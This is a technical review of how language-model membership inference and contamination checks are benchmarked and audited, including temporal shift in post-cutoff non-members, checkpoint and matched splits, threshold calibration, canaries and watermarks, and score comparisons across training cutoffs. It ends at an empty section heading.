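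On Wikipedia, the loss attack clearly beats the blind classifier under the strict filter. The filter may have removed non-members that the model had mostly read, making the labels more accurate and revealing real memorisation. Alternatively, the remaining articles may be unusual in ways that affect the model's probabilities but not word counts. AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing the attack on a control model would help, because only the second explanation predicts a high AUC there.

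Duan and colleagues themselves warn against using the strict filter to build benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* explains why filtering only one side makes members and non-members differ even with a random split. Suppose a collection contains two nearly identical documents on a rare subject. If both land in the training portion, ordinary deduplication keeps one, but if both land in the test portion, a filter that compares test documents only with training documents keeps both. Rare documents therefore come in pairs more often among non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it fixes this, but only the developer can do that.

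How much overlap to tolerate remains a matter of judgement. Meeus and colleagues recommend MIMIR's mild version without the GitHub files. In OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues object that the mild version's 80% limit is too permissive. It allows 41 of the 52 sequences in a 64-word extract to occur in the training data without disqualifying the extract. They instead filter the non-members strictly and then choose members to match those that remain.

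### Random splits of public training data

When the training data is public, researchers don't need to infer membership from dates. The simplest alternative is to use a random set of texts that the developer held out before training as the non-members, as in MIMIR. Meeus and colleagues tested 11 detectors on MIMIR's mild version, excluding GitHub, with 500 members and 500 non-members from each source. Every AUC was between 0.468 and 0.539. The detectors included five recent ones whose inventors had reported improvements over older methods, mostly on time-split benchmarks.

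Jiang, Liu and Koyejo (2025), in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, extend the approach to OLMo and a smaller model they trained. They remove duplicates within and between the groups at several strengths and add statistical tests for differences that simpler checks miss.

Because the Pile is too small to train a current large model, Das and colleagues suggest using DataComp-LM instead. Its developers collected 240 trillion tokens of web text, drew smaller pools from it at random and trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. Texts outside a model's pool can serve as non-members, as long as the benchmark builder applies the same quality filter that the developers applied to the pool.

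### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Developers shuffle the training data and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At a given checkpoint, the texts the model has already trained on are members and those it has not yet reached are non-members. This works like a time split, with position in training replacing publication date. Because the order is random, the two groups should not differ in age or style.

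Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, used this idea to build OLMoMIA from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Members come from before training step 100,000 and non-members from steps 400,000 to 500,000. To vary how different the two groups were, they sorted each group into 50 clusters by meaning. The "easy" version uses the most dissimilar pair of clusters, the "hard" version uses the most similar pair, and the "medium" version uses a pair in between. A "random" version ignores the clusters.

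Their own detector, EM-MIA, puts each text in front of the others as a prefix and measures how the model's predictions change. It starts from rough membership scores, uses them to find the prefixes that best separate likely members from likely non-members, and revises the scores accordingly. After a few rounds the scores settle. AUCs for texts of up to 64 tokens were:

| Version | Loss attack | EM-MIA |
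|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.325 | 0.998 |
| Medium | 0.589 | 0.983 |
| Hard | 0.433 | 0.472 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.514 |

The rows differ only in the choice of texts; the models and the definition of membership stay the same. EM-MIA is at chance on the random version, so its near-perfect score on the easy one must come almost entirely from the difference between the clusters. It also averages 0.97 or more on WikiMIA, where the groups differ in date. Kim and colleagues argue that a range of difficulty is realistic, because the texts people want to test may come from quite different sources than the training data. They are right, but a detector that succeeds only when the sources differ is of no use to someone whose texts all come from one source.

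Even the hard version is biased. The loss attack's AUC is 0.433, and with 500 texts on each side the standard error is 0.018, so the result is too far below chance (0.5) to be luck. Two clusters can be close in meaning and still differ in how predictable their texts are.

*CheckMIABench*, which Wang, Wang, Li and Neel presented in July 2026, uses checkpoints without the clusters and tests for hidden differences between members and non-members. Its blind classifiers include one based on BERT, a small language model that picks up more than word counts. All of them scored between 0.490 and 0.505. For Pythia, the benchmark uses the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the data. Six detectors had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

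These results are evidence against only the detectors tested. *CheckMIABench* cites work from 2026 in which an attack that required much more compute, using many specially trained reference models, succeeded on pretraining data.

A benchmark builder who copies the design must take non-members from the short stretch of training data between the checkpoint and the end of the first pass. Pythia's training went through the deduplicated Pile about one and a half times, so later steps repeat texts the model was already trained on. The method also requires the exact order of the training data, which few developers publish.

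### Matching members to non-members in OLMo-Detect

OLMo-Detect, from October 2026, covers nine types of text from OLMo 2's pretraining, mid-training and post-training. For some types, the developers had held out texts that could serve as non-members. For others, the only available non-members were texts they had rejected for low quality, which would normally be easy to tell apart from the members.

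Shi and colleagues dealt with this by sampling close to the quality threshold, much as Meeus and colleagues sampled close to a date. The developers had kept web pages with a quality score of at least 0.01811. The benchmark's members score just above that threshold, and its non-members score just below it, with an average of 0.01809. For Stack Exchange, the threshold was three votes for the question and five for the answer.

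After filtering the non-members for overlap, they searched for members that matched them in date and vocabulary. The search starts with one selection of members and keeps swapping texts. It usually accepts a swap that improves the match, and occasionally one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck. Vocabulary counts through the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' word frequencies P and Q:

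$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The measure of difference in word frequencies is 0 when the two groups' frequencies are identical and 1 when the groups share no words. In the finished benchmark it is between 0.01 and 0.15. Where dates are available, they match closely. For example, the average dates of the academic papers in the two groups are 14 and 15 December 2022.

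After the matching, the blind AUC averages 0.50. The top detector score is 0.68, reached by both zlib, one of the oldest and simplest detectors, and a detector that learns from labelled examples. The latter's score falls to 0.61 when its examples come from other types of text. Scores are lowest on academic papers, where the more effective detectors average an AUC of 0.50. In a benchmark built from arXiv abstracts, even a blind AUC of 0.53 could therefore exceed any real signal.

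When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, EM-MIA's score changed the most, by 0.42. It averages 0.57 on the matched version. Together with the OLMoMIA results, this makes it fairly clear that EM-MIA's high scores on WikiMIA came from the texts themselves.

The matching compares the frequencies of single tokens, while the overlap filter removes non-members that share long phrases with the training data. Members may therefore still contain more stock phrases, which a bag-of-words classifier would not detect but a language model would predict easily. The groups are also small (150 web pages on each side, for example), so a blind AUC near 0.5 for one type of text is weak evidence that the matching worked. The evidence is stronger because the AUC is close to 0.5 for all nine types.

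### Assigning membership at random

If a model's weights are downloadable, a benchmark builder can fine-tune it on a random half of the post-cutoff abstracts, which become members, and keep the other half as non-members. The labels are certain, and there is no temporal shift because both halves come from the same months. Meeus and colleagues recommend this method for comparing detectors with little compute, but they caution that nobody knows how well the results carry over to pretraining, where the model trains on far more text.

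Planting texts during pretraining avoids that objection. Meeus and colleagues tested detectors on invented passages that an earlier project had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.509 on passages planted 10 times, 0.547 on those planted 100 times and 0.626 on those planted 1,000 times. Given such a low score after 1,000 repetitions, scores near chance on ordinary text are unsurprising. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applies random assignment to OLMo 2. It uses 24 checkpoints from each of two training runs, so every document has a score from a matched pair of models at each stage.

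### Which repair suits which model

A builder's options depend mainly on what the developer has published, and for commercial models they are limited. For GPT-6 Astra, the safe date for non-members falls five months after the stated cutoff, so the groups must be at least that far apart, even if the builder accepts members from the thinly covered last weeks before the cutoff. The builder then has to reduce the remaining differences between the groups by selecting which texts to include. If a blind baseline still scores well above 0.5 after that, the benchmark is not fit for testing detectors.

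| Model | Suitable repair | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open data, such as Pythia or OLMo 2 | Drop the dates. Use held-out texts or a checkpoint split, or match members to non-members as in OLMo-Detect | Whether results carry over to larger commercial models |
| Open weights but undisclosed data, such as Llama | Sample as close to the cutoff as the documentation safely allows, then select similar texts and check them on an older control model. To compare detectors, fine-tune on a random half of the new texts | Whether the supposed members were in the training data |
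| Closed, such as GPT-6 Astra | Keep the gap that late data collection requires, select similar texts from a large source, and discard the set if a blind baseline still separates the groups | Whether the supposed members were in the training data, and differences that the blind baseline misses |

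## Using post-cutoff text to set thresholds in an audit

An auditor applies a detector to texts, such as a newspaper's archive, whose membership nobody outside the developer knows. To accuse the developer of training on them, the auditor needs a threshold and an estimate of how often texts the model never trained on would exceed it. Post-cutoff text seems an obvious source for this estimate because the model almost certainly never trained on it.

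The auditor scores n post-cutoff texts and picks a threshold t that only a small share α of them exceed:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[s(x_i) > t\right] = \alpha$$

With 1,000 post-cutoff articles and a false-positive rate of α = 5%, the threshold t is the score that 50 of the articles exceed. The auditor then flags any older text that scores above t as a member.

### What a flag is worth

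Even a correct false positive rate does not tell the auditor how likely a flagged text is to be a member. That also depends on q, the share of members among the audited texts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot q}{\text{TPR}\cdot q + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-q)}$$

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports an experiment in which researchers at KTH in Stockholm took 7,814 matched pairs of texts, randomly chose one text from each pair, and reran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with the chosen texts inserted. They compared the new model with the original, which had trained on the same data apart from the insertions. No outside auditor would have such a good reference model, yet for previously unseen texts inserted once, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate caught only 3.8% of members. At those rates, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how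 many of the audited texts are members: 79% if half are, 17% if 5% are, and less than 1% if 0.2% are.

A publisher making an accusation needs a very low false positive rate. For someone removing leaked questions from a test, misses are the bigger problem, because leaked questions that the detector overlooks continue to inflate the score (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026, *When Benchmarks Leak*).

The non-members also have to resemble the audited texts. The KTH researchers first used one threshold for academic papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and the papers' high scores largely determined that threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 16.5%, and to 52.0% for Stack Exchange posts. Date can distort a threshold in the same way as text type, and post-cutoff text is always newer than the audited texts.

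### BookMIA and the Books3 audit

Shi and colleagues used post-cutoff books to test whether GPT-3 had been trained on copyrighted books. Their members were 50 books that earlier research found ChatGPT had memorised, and their non-members were 50 books first published in 2023. They took 100 random 512-word extracts from each book, 10,000 in all. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.88 on this set, which is called BookMIA.

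They then chose the threshold that classified the most extracts correctly. This does not hold the false positive rate to a chosen value. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 means that the most accurate threshold wrongly flags about 20% of the extracts from new books.

Shi and colleagues used this threshold to audit 100 books from Books3, a collection of books within the Pile, again taking 100 extracts from each. The audit flagged more than half of the extracts in nearly 90% of the books. The researchers called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had been trained on copyrighted books from Books3.

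GPT-3 may well have been trained on Books3 books, but the audit is weak evidence for it. The Books3 books are all older than the 2023 books used to set the threshold, and a blind classifier can separate BookMIA's old and new books with an AUC of 0.914. The audit has no control group of old books that GPT-3 did not train on, so we can't tell whether the threshold would have flagged most of their extracts too. Using heavily memorised books as members probably had the opposite effect, because it would have raised the threshold and made the audit miss some ordinary members.

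### How temporal shift changes the false positive rate

Suppose a detector's scores on post-cutoff books follow a bell curve with an average of −9.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. An auditor who wants only 5% of these books to exceed the threshold sets it 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at −7.36. Old books that were not in the training data score higher, with an average of −8.0 and the same standard deviation, because the model predicts their vocabulary and subjects better. The threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above their average, so 26% of them exceed it.

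In general, if old unseen texts score δ standard deviations higher than new ones, the real false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{old}} = 1 - \Phi(z_{1-\alpha} - \delta)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations, and z with the subscript 1 − α is the cut that leaves a share α above it.

| Intended rate | Real rate, δ = 0.5 | Real rate, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
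| 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | 37% | 56% |

A publisher who audits 1,000 old articles at an intended false-positive rate of 5%, none of them in the training data, would expect 50 false accusations but get 260 if δ is 1. The rate rises by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, ninefold at 1% compared with fivefold at 5%. The last row roughly matches BookMIA's situation. With δ = 1, an average old book that GPT-3 had never trained on would have more than half of its extracts flagged.

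A shift of this size is realistic. Duan and colleagues set a 5% threshold on later Wikipedia articles, and it wrongly flagged 24.3% of older non-members, close to the 26% in the table.

A threshold set on one kind of text may not control false positives on another, which *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) lists among the obstacles to using detectors in court. Collecting more post-cutoff text does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

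### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI's models recognise paywalled text from 34 books by the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. They used Duarte and colleagues' DE-COP quiz, in which a model has to pick out the original paragraph from among three paraphrases. The paragraphs were about 120 words long, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. Each question was asked 24 times, once for each order of the four options. A book's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over its paragraphs.

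Random guessing would give 25%. On books published after the training cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 31% right, GPT-4o Mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%, evidently because stronger models are better at telling human prose from a paraphrase. An auditor who took any score above 25% as a sign of training would accuse all three. Rosenblat and colleagues instead compared books from before and after each model's cutoff, leaving out those from the cutoff year. On the paywalled text they found:

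| Model | Training cutoff | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 | 0.28 to 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.77 |

Two features of the audit were meant to separate membership from date. The paraphrases in the quiz have the same subject, names and dates as the original. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini also have the same cutoff, so a difference between old and new books should affect both. But GPT-4o Mini is a smaller model, and it may be worse both at memorising books and at detecting signs of their age. Its low score therefore doesn't rule out temporal shift as an explanation for GPT-4o's higher score.

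Rosenblat and colleagues ran a more direct check by pretending that the cutoff fell on other dates. If style drifted steadily, false cutoffs should separate the books about as well as the real one. When they scored single paragraphs instead of whole books, they got AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for earlier false cutoffs and 0.635 for the real one. The difference is only weak evidence of membership, because the interval around 0.635 runs from 0.504 to 0.750, which includes most of the false-cutoff results.

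Some false cutoffs later than the real one gave even higher AUCs, so the researchers re-examined the five books they had treated as unseen. The publisher had put draft chapters of two of them online before October 2023. GPT-4o recognised one, *Building Green Software*, as well as it did the suspected members. Excluding that book raised the AUC on all text, public and paywalled, from 0.79 to 0.86. A formal publication date therefore doesn't establish that a book is a non-member, even if the book is behind a paywall.

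GPT-4o's baseline thus consists of five books, or three without the two that were partly online. When Rosenblat and colleagues shuffled the before and after labels at random, 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC of 0.82 or more. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but five books are too few to show what is typical of unseen books. GPT-4o's training data could also have included passages from these books that were quoted elsewhere or pasted into ChatGPT by users. The authors also have an interest in the result, because Tim O'Reilly runs the publisher and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

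The study also shows the risk of choosing a threshold on the same books the auditor then scores. Duarte and colleagues pick the threshold that best separates the two groups, use it to turn each book's score into a yes or no, and compute AUC from those labels. This raises GPT-4o Mini's AUC on the paywalled text from 0.56 to 0.66, although the model's answers are the same.

### Detectors that train on post-cutoff text

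Some detectors use post-cutoff text as an input as well as for calibration. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues train the model a little further on known non-members and measure how much each suspect text's score changes:

$$\text{FSD}(x) = S(x; f) - S(x; f')$$

Here f is the original model, f′ is the fine-tuned one, and S is a score such as perplexity. The idea is that fine-tuning makes other unseen texts from the same source much easier to predict, while the model has less room to improve on a text from its original training data. If perplexity falls from 15 to 9 on one article and from 12 to 11 on another, the changes are 6 and 1, and the detector rates the second article as more likely to be a member.

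On WikiMIA, this raised the AUC of perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 0.64 to 0.92, and about 100 non-members were enough for most of the gain. On BookMIA, the AUC of the zlib detector rose from 0.474 to 0.999.

Such large gains are suspicious because the fine-tuning texts are all new. A model fine-tuned on pages about 2023 learns how often the year 2023 appears and how people write about its events. This makes other pages from 2023 easier to predict, but not pages from 2014, even if neither was in the original training data.

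Zhang and colleagues tested for this by editing the dates in WikiMIA. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when they deleted dates and to 0.71 when they changed every year to 2023. They conclude that the method still works without a date difference, since plain perplexity scored only 0.62 and 0.54 on the edited texts. But the edited pages still describe events from different years, so fine-tuning could have taught the model the newer names and topics. Their results on the Pile are better evidence, because its members and non-members come from the same collections. Averaged over 20 types of text, the AUC rose from 0.503 to 0.625, which may be a real gain but is much smaller than the one on WikiMIA.

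An auditor could check for this by fine-tuning an older control model on the same texts and seeing whether its scores separate the two groups as well.

### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper may only need to show that a developer used its archive, not any particular article. Dataset inference tests for this by pooling weak evidence from many texts. As *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes it, the auditor computes several detector scores for a suspect collection and for a reference collection that the model never trained on. The auditor uses half of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores, then runs a t-test on the other half to check whether the suspect collection scores higher on average.

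Pooling is powerful. In the KTH experiment, the average effect of one insertion was 0.71 times the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

or 13 matched pairs. With a weaker reference model, the public checkpoint from before that training stage, the number rises to 87.

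But pooling magnifies bias as well. If τ is the average effect of training, b is a difference between the collections that has nothing to do with training, and σ is the standard deviation, the test statistic is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{(\tau + b)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model never trained on the suspect texts, so τ is 0, and b is only a tenth of σ. With 1,000 texts, t is 3.2, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. If the suspect texts are a newspaper's old articles and the reference is its post-cutoff ones, temporal shift contributes to b, and a larger archive makes a false accusation more likely. In an extreme case, the KTH researchers compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted, and the test classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

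The test portions of standard benchmarks can also fail as a reference, although they usually date from the same time as the training portions. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on three sizes of OLMo 2 with three benchmarks, using each one's test questions as the reference for its training questions. The models had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. The method flagged all three benchmarks on all three models. They suggest that the test questions may differ from the training ones in difficulty or style. On random splits of the Pile, the same method was right in 28 of 32 cases.

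They also tried two methods that need no outside reference collection:

- Post-hoc dataset inference trains a small model to write artificial continuations of the suspect texts, which then serve as non-members. With 2,000 documents to learn from, the continuations were so unlike the real text that a classifier could tell them apart with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 without querying the audited model, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. When the generator learned from nearly the whole collection, 23 were right.
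- CoDeC puts another text from the same collection in front of each one and counts how often this makes the model less confident. An example should help less if the model already knows the collection. The method gave nearly the same score to the training and test portions of a collection, so it could not show which of them the model had trained on.

Across all methods and models with known answers, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive ones as failures. This total mixes easy and hard cases, so an auditor should not expect 60% accuracy from any one method.

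### The argument that no detector can prove training

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better detectors would not solve the problem. To prove that a model f trained on a text x, the accuser has to show that the detector would rarely flag x if the developer had left it out. The relevant false positive rate is

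$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[s(f,x) > t\right]$$

where D is the developer's training data. The probability is over repeated training runs without x. Nobody outside the company knows D, and retraining a large commercial model would cost far too much anyway.

Scoring post-cutoff texts measures how often one fixed model flags texts other than x, the text being audited. It does not measure the false positive rate for x, which is how often models trained without x would flag it. Suppose half of all training runs without x would, by chance, produce a model that gives x a high score, while every other non-member always scores low. The auditor would find no false positives among the post-cutoff texts, although the true rate for x is 50%.

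They argue that narrowing the date window does not fix the method, because the developer may have collected the source years before the cutoff. In that case, none of the supposed members would be in the training data.

Another proposal is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have collected. But drafts are usually less polished, and publication leads other people to write about the work. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and nearly chosen "Leo Osborne", a model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him.

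The KTH experiment supports this last point. When the researchers inserted some arXiv papers, the average log-probability per token of the papers they had left out rose by 0.042. Inserting a paper itself added only another 0.023. Near-copies pose a similar problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that detectors often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagined a developer using this to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a high score cannot prove an individual copyright claim.

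For open models, the objection about training luck is less serious. OLMo 2's developers released a second run of the same training stage with the data in a different order. On texts that neither run had trained on, the two models' average log-probabilities typically differed by 0.0075, a third of the average effect of inserting a text once. Using the second run as the reference kept 92% of the exact reference's AUC advantage over chance. This evidence comes from one small model with public training data, so it does not answer the objection for GPT or Claude.

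Another reply is that an audit can be useful without being proof. Rosenblat and colleagues present their results as a reason to require disclosure and say that such tests cannot replace it. That is a reasonable use of an AUC of 0.82 from 24 books, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether a particular book was in the training data.

### Planted sequences, watermarks and extraction

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. One is a random string, or canary, that the publisher plants in a page before the developer collects it. The publisher draws the string from a large set of equally likely ones and later ranks it among the alternatives by the model's score. If the model never trained on the planted string, that string is no likelier to rank high than any other. The chance that it lands among the top k of N candidates is therefore

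$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

A publisher might hide a random nine-digit code in a page's HTML, then rank it against 999 unused codes drawn in the same way. If the test flags a model only when the planted code ranks first, its false positive rate is at most 0.1%. This bound holds even if the model behaves oddly, because the randomness comes from the choice of code, not from the training. The bound fails if people discuss or quote the code, so the code should be meaningless and invisible to readers.

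However, models memorize such strings poorly. Even after 1,000 repetitions, the passages planted in CroissantLLM were hard to detect. In the KTH experiment, the detection rate for real papers at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% when they were inserted once to 41% at four insertions and 79% at eight, though each of the higher counts had only about 100 pairs. But deduplication may remove a code that is repeated across a site.

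Planting a different code in every page avoids this and lets the publisher pool the results. If the model trained on none of the codes, each code should beat half of its alternatives on average, and the mean over n pages has a standard error of 0.289/√n. With 400 pages, that is 0.014. An average of 55% would then be about 3.5 standard errors above chance, even though no single code's result would be conclusive.

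A watermark spreads the random signal through the text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model write or rewrite the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the bias, which a statistical test can detect. The method suits text that the publisher is willing to let a machine reword, which excludes most novels.

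The third kind of evidence is extraction, in which the accuser gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. If the accuser tries P prompts and each could plausibly lead to any of U continuations, all about equally likely, the chance of a match without training on the passage is at most about P/U. For a passage of several sentences, U is enormous. The estimate is rough because nobody can count the plausible continuations. Extraction also works only on text that the model has memorised well.

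Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the text, so a publisher who starts today can only test future models. For older text, the remaining options are to extract it from the model or check the developer's records. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

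## Comparing test scores before and after the cutoff

Someone who only wants to know whether leaked questions inflated a model's test score can compare its scores on questions dated before and after its training cutoff, without using a detector.

If the model does better on the older questions, one possible explanation is leakage, meaning that text giving away the answers reached the training data. Leakage includes contamination by the test itself, but it also covers other text, such as news reports of an event that the model later has to predict in a forecasting test.

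### Early studies

In an informal test in March 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent easy ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021, the stated cutoff of both models, and 1,378 from after it. They also used 765 older and 72 newer puzzles from Project Euler, a site where each problem has a single, usually numerical, answer. On Codeforces, the models wrote programs, which were scored by the share of test cases they passed.

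They did more than compare averages. People post solutions to these problems on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a model that had memorised solutions should do best on the problems that appear there most often. Roberts and colleagues counted those appearances and fitted a regression in which difficulty and GitHub presence could each have a different effect before and after the cutoff:

$$\text{pass rate} \sim (\text{difficulty} + \text{GitHub presence}) \times \text{after cutoff}$$

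On older Codeforces problems, each extra unit of GitHub presence (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 1.045. The multiplier was 1.000 on newer Codeforces problems and 1.478 on older Project Euler problems. If GPT-4 had a 30% chance of passing, one extra unit would raise it to about 31% on older Codeforces problems and 39% on older Project Euler problems. Neither model solved any of the newer Project Euler problems, so the multiplier can't be estimated for them.

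If the link between a problem's popularity and a model's success disappears after the cutoff, that is better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because harder new problems would lower scores without necessarily breaking the link. But the regression treats each test case as a separate trial, even though one program determines all the results for a problem, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow. Popular old problems may also be the ones that use standard techniques, which a model can learn from many other sources.

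In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked at whole datasets instead of single questions. Researchers often say a model solves a task "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of it. This is wrong if the training data contained worked examples of the task, which Li and Flanigan call task contamination. They ran 12 models on 16 classification datasets, giving 136 model-dataset pairs where the dataset was older than the end of the model's data collection and 56 where it was newer. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer.

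Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. The 192 pairs reuse the same models and datasets, so the statistical test overstates the amount of independent evidence. Li and Flanigan then looked at the 51 newer pairs where they could not get the model to produce examples of the task. The model clearly beat the baseline in only one of them. All the models came out by March 2023, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do on a new task. Li and Flanigan describe comparison by date as good at catching contamination but prone to false alarms.

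*LiveCodeBench* (2024) made such comparisons routine for programming. It collects problems from contests on LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, and dates each one by its contest. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's only attempt passes every test. Anyone can plot this score by the problems' month of release and look for a fall at the model's cutoff. Early plots showed falls for several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

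### Why scores can drop without leakage

The later questions may be harder. In the Codeforces problems that Roberts and colleagues collected, the median length of a public test input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, report that later LiveCodeBench contests are harder too. Li and Flanigan checked for this using smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for each task. These models did no worse on the newer datasets, and release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in their accuracy.

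Another check is to compare against scores that leakage should affect less. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) sorted programming tasks by release date and tested GPT-4o in four languages. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its scores barely changed in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks were just harder, scores in all four languages should have fallen. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low, so they had less room to fall.

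Later questions may also cover less familiar topics. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small models on web text from a single year each and tested them on text from other years. Predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the years widened, and they worsened more when the test text was newer than the training text. A model should therefore do somewhat worse on recent material even if no test questions leaked.

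Scores can also drift with the date of the source text, even when no cutoff is crossed. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, all much older than the models, and found that scores were higher for later articles. On a test of predicting citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, the same models scored lower on later papers. A comparison of two distant periods therefore measures this drift along with any leakage.

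Finally, a model may legitimately know more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. This matters most in backtests, where researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, using only events settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves.

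Their score is the model's improvement over a forecast by a crowd of people. For a crowd forecast c, a model forecast P and an outcome Y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

$$s = (c - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2$$

The score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's, so if the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and it happened, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Four of the five models scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who ran the usual check would have wrongly concluded that there was leakage in four models, since the events could not have appeared in their training data.

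When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on questions from the same few months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. They attribute the original gaps to the models' fading knowledge of the world, but the experiment doesn't rule out a change in the questions or a crowd that forecast better in later months. Under any of these explanations, the original gaps would be an equally serious false alarm about contamination.

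### Why leakage can leave no drop

Some new questions are copies of old ones. Suppose leakage adds 20 points to a model's score on questions it has trained on, and examiners recycled 30% of this year's questions from earlier papers. The model gains 20 points on the old questions and 6 on the new ones, so the drop is only 14 points, and it would be zero if examiners had recycled every question.

A new dataset can also reach a developer before its official release. Li and Flanigan found that later GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on FOMC, a dataset of US Federal Reserve statements that was released after the models' training data had been collected. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it while preparing it, and OpenAI may have trained on those queries.

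Leakage may also reach the model without helping it. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, Zhang and Stadie work out the gain as

$$\text{gain} = w\,(1 - p_0)$$

where p₀ is the chance that the model would have solved the problem anyway and w is the chance that it reproduces a memorised solution. A model that honestly solves 95% of a test can gain at most 5 points, even if it memorised every answer. Strong models on easy tests will therefore show little or no drop, however contaminated the test is. A model that saw a hard problem once may also have retained too little to use, so w is close to zero and there is again no gain.

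Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, collected 322 contest problems in which a program must query a judge for hidden information as it runs. For each year, they plotted the average score of six models on all problems from that year onward. A sharp drop would have suggested that memorised problems from one period were raising the scores, but they found only gradual changes. However, this kind of chart can hide a drop, because each point also averages in all later problems.

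That is only partly reassuring, because averages of this kind make a sudden drop look gradual. For example, if a model solved 60% of the problems from 2016 to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025, with equally many problems from each year, the plotted average would be 58% for 2016 onward, 55% for 2022 onward, 50% for 2024 onward and 40% for 2025. Yearly steps are also too coarse for recent models. GPT-5.2's training data runs to August 2025, so the 2025 problems include some from both sides of its cutoff. A chart of monthly scores would be more informative, but 322 problems spread over many years are too few for that.

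### How the wording of a question changes the result

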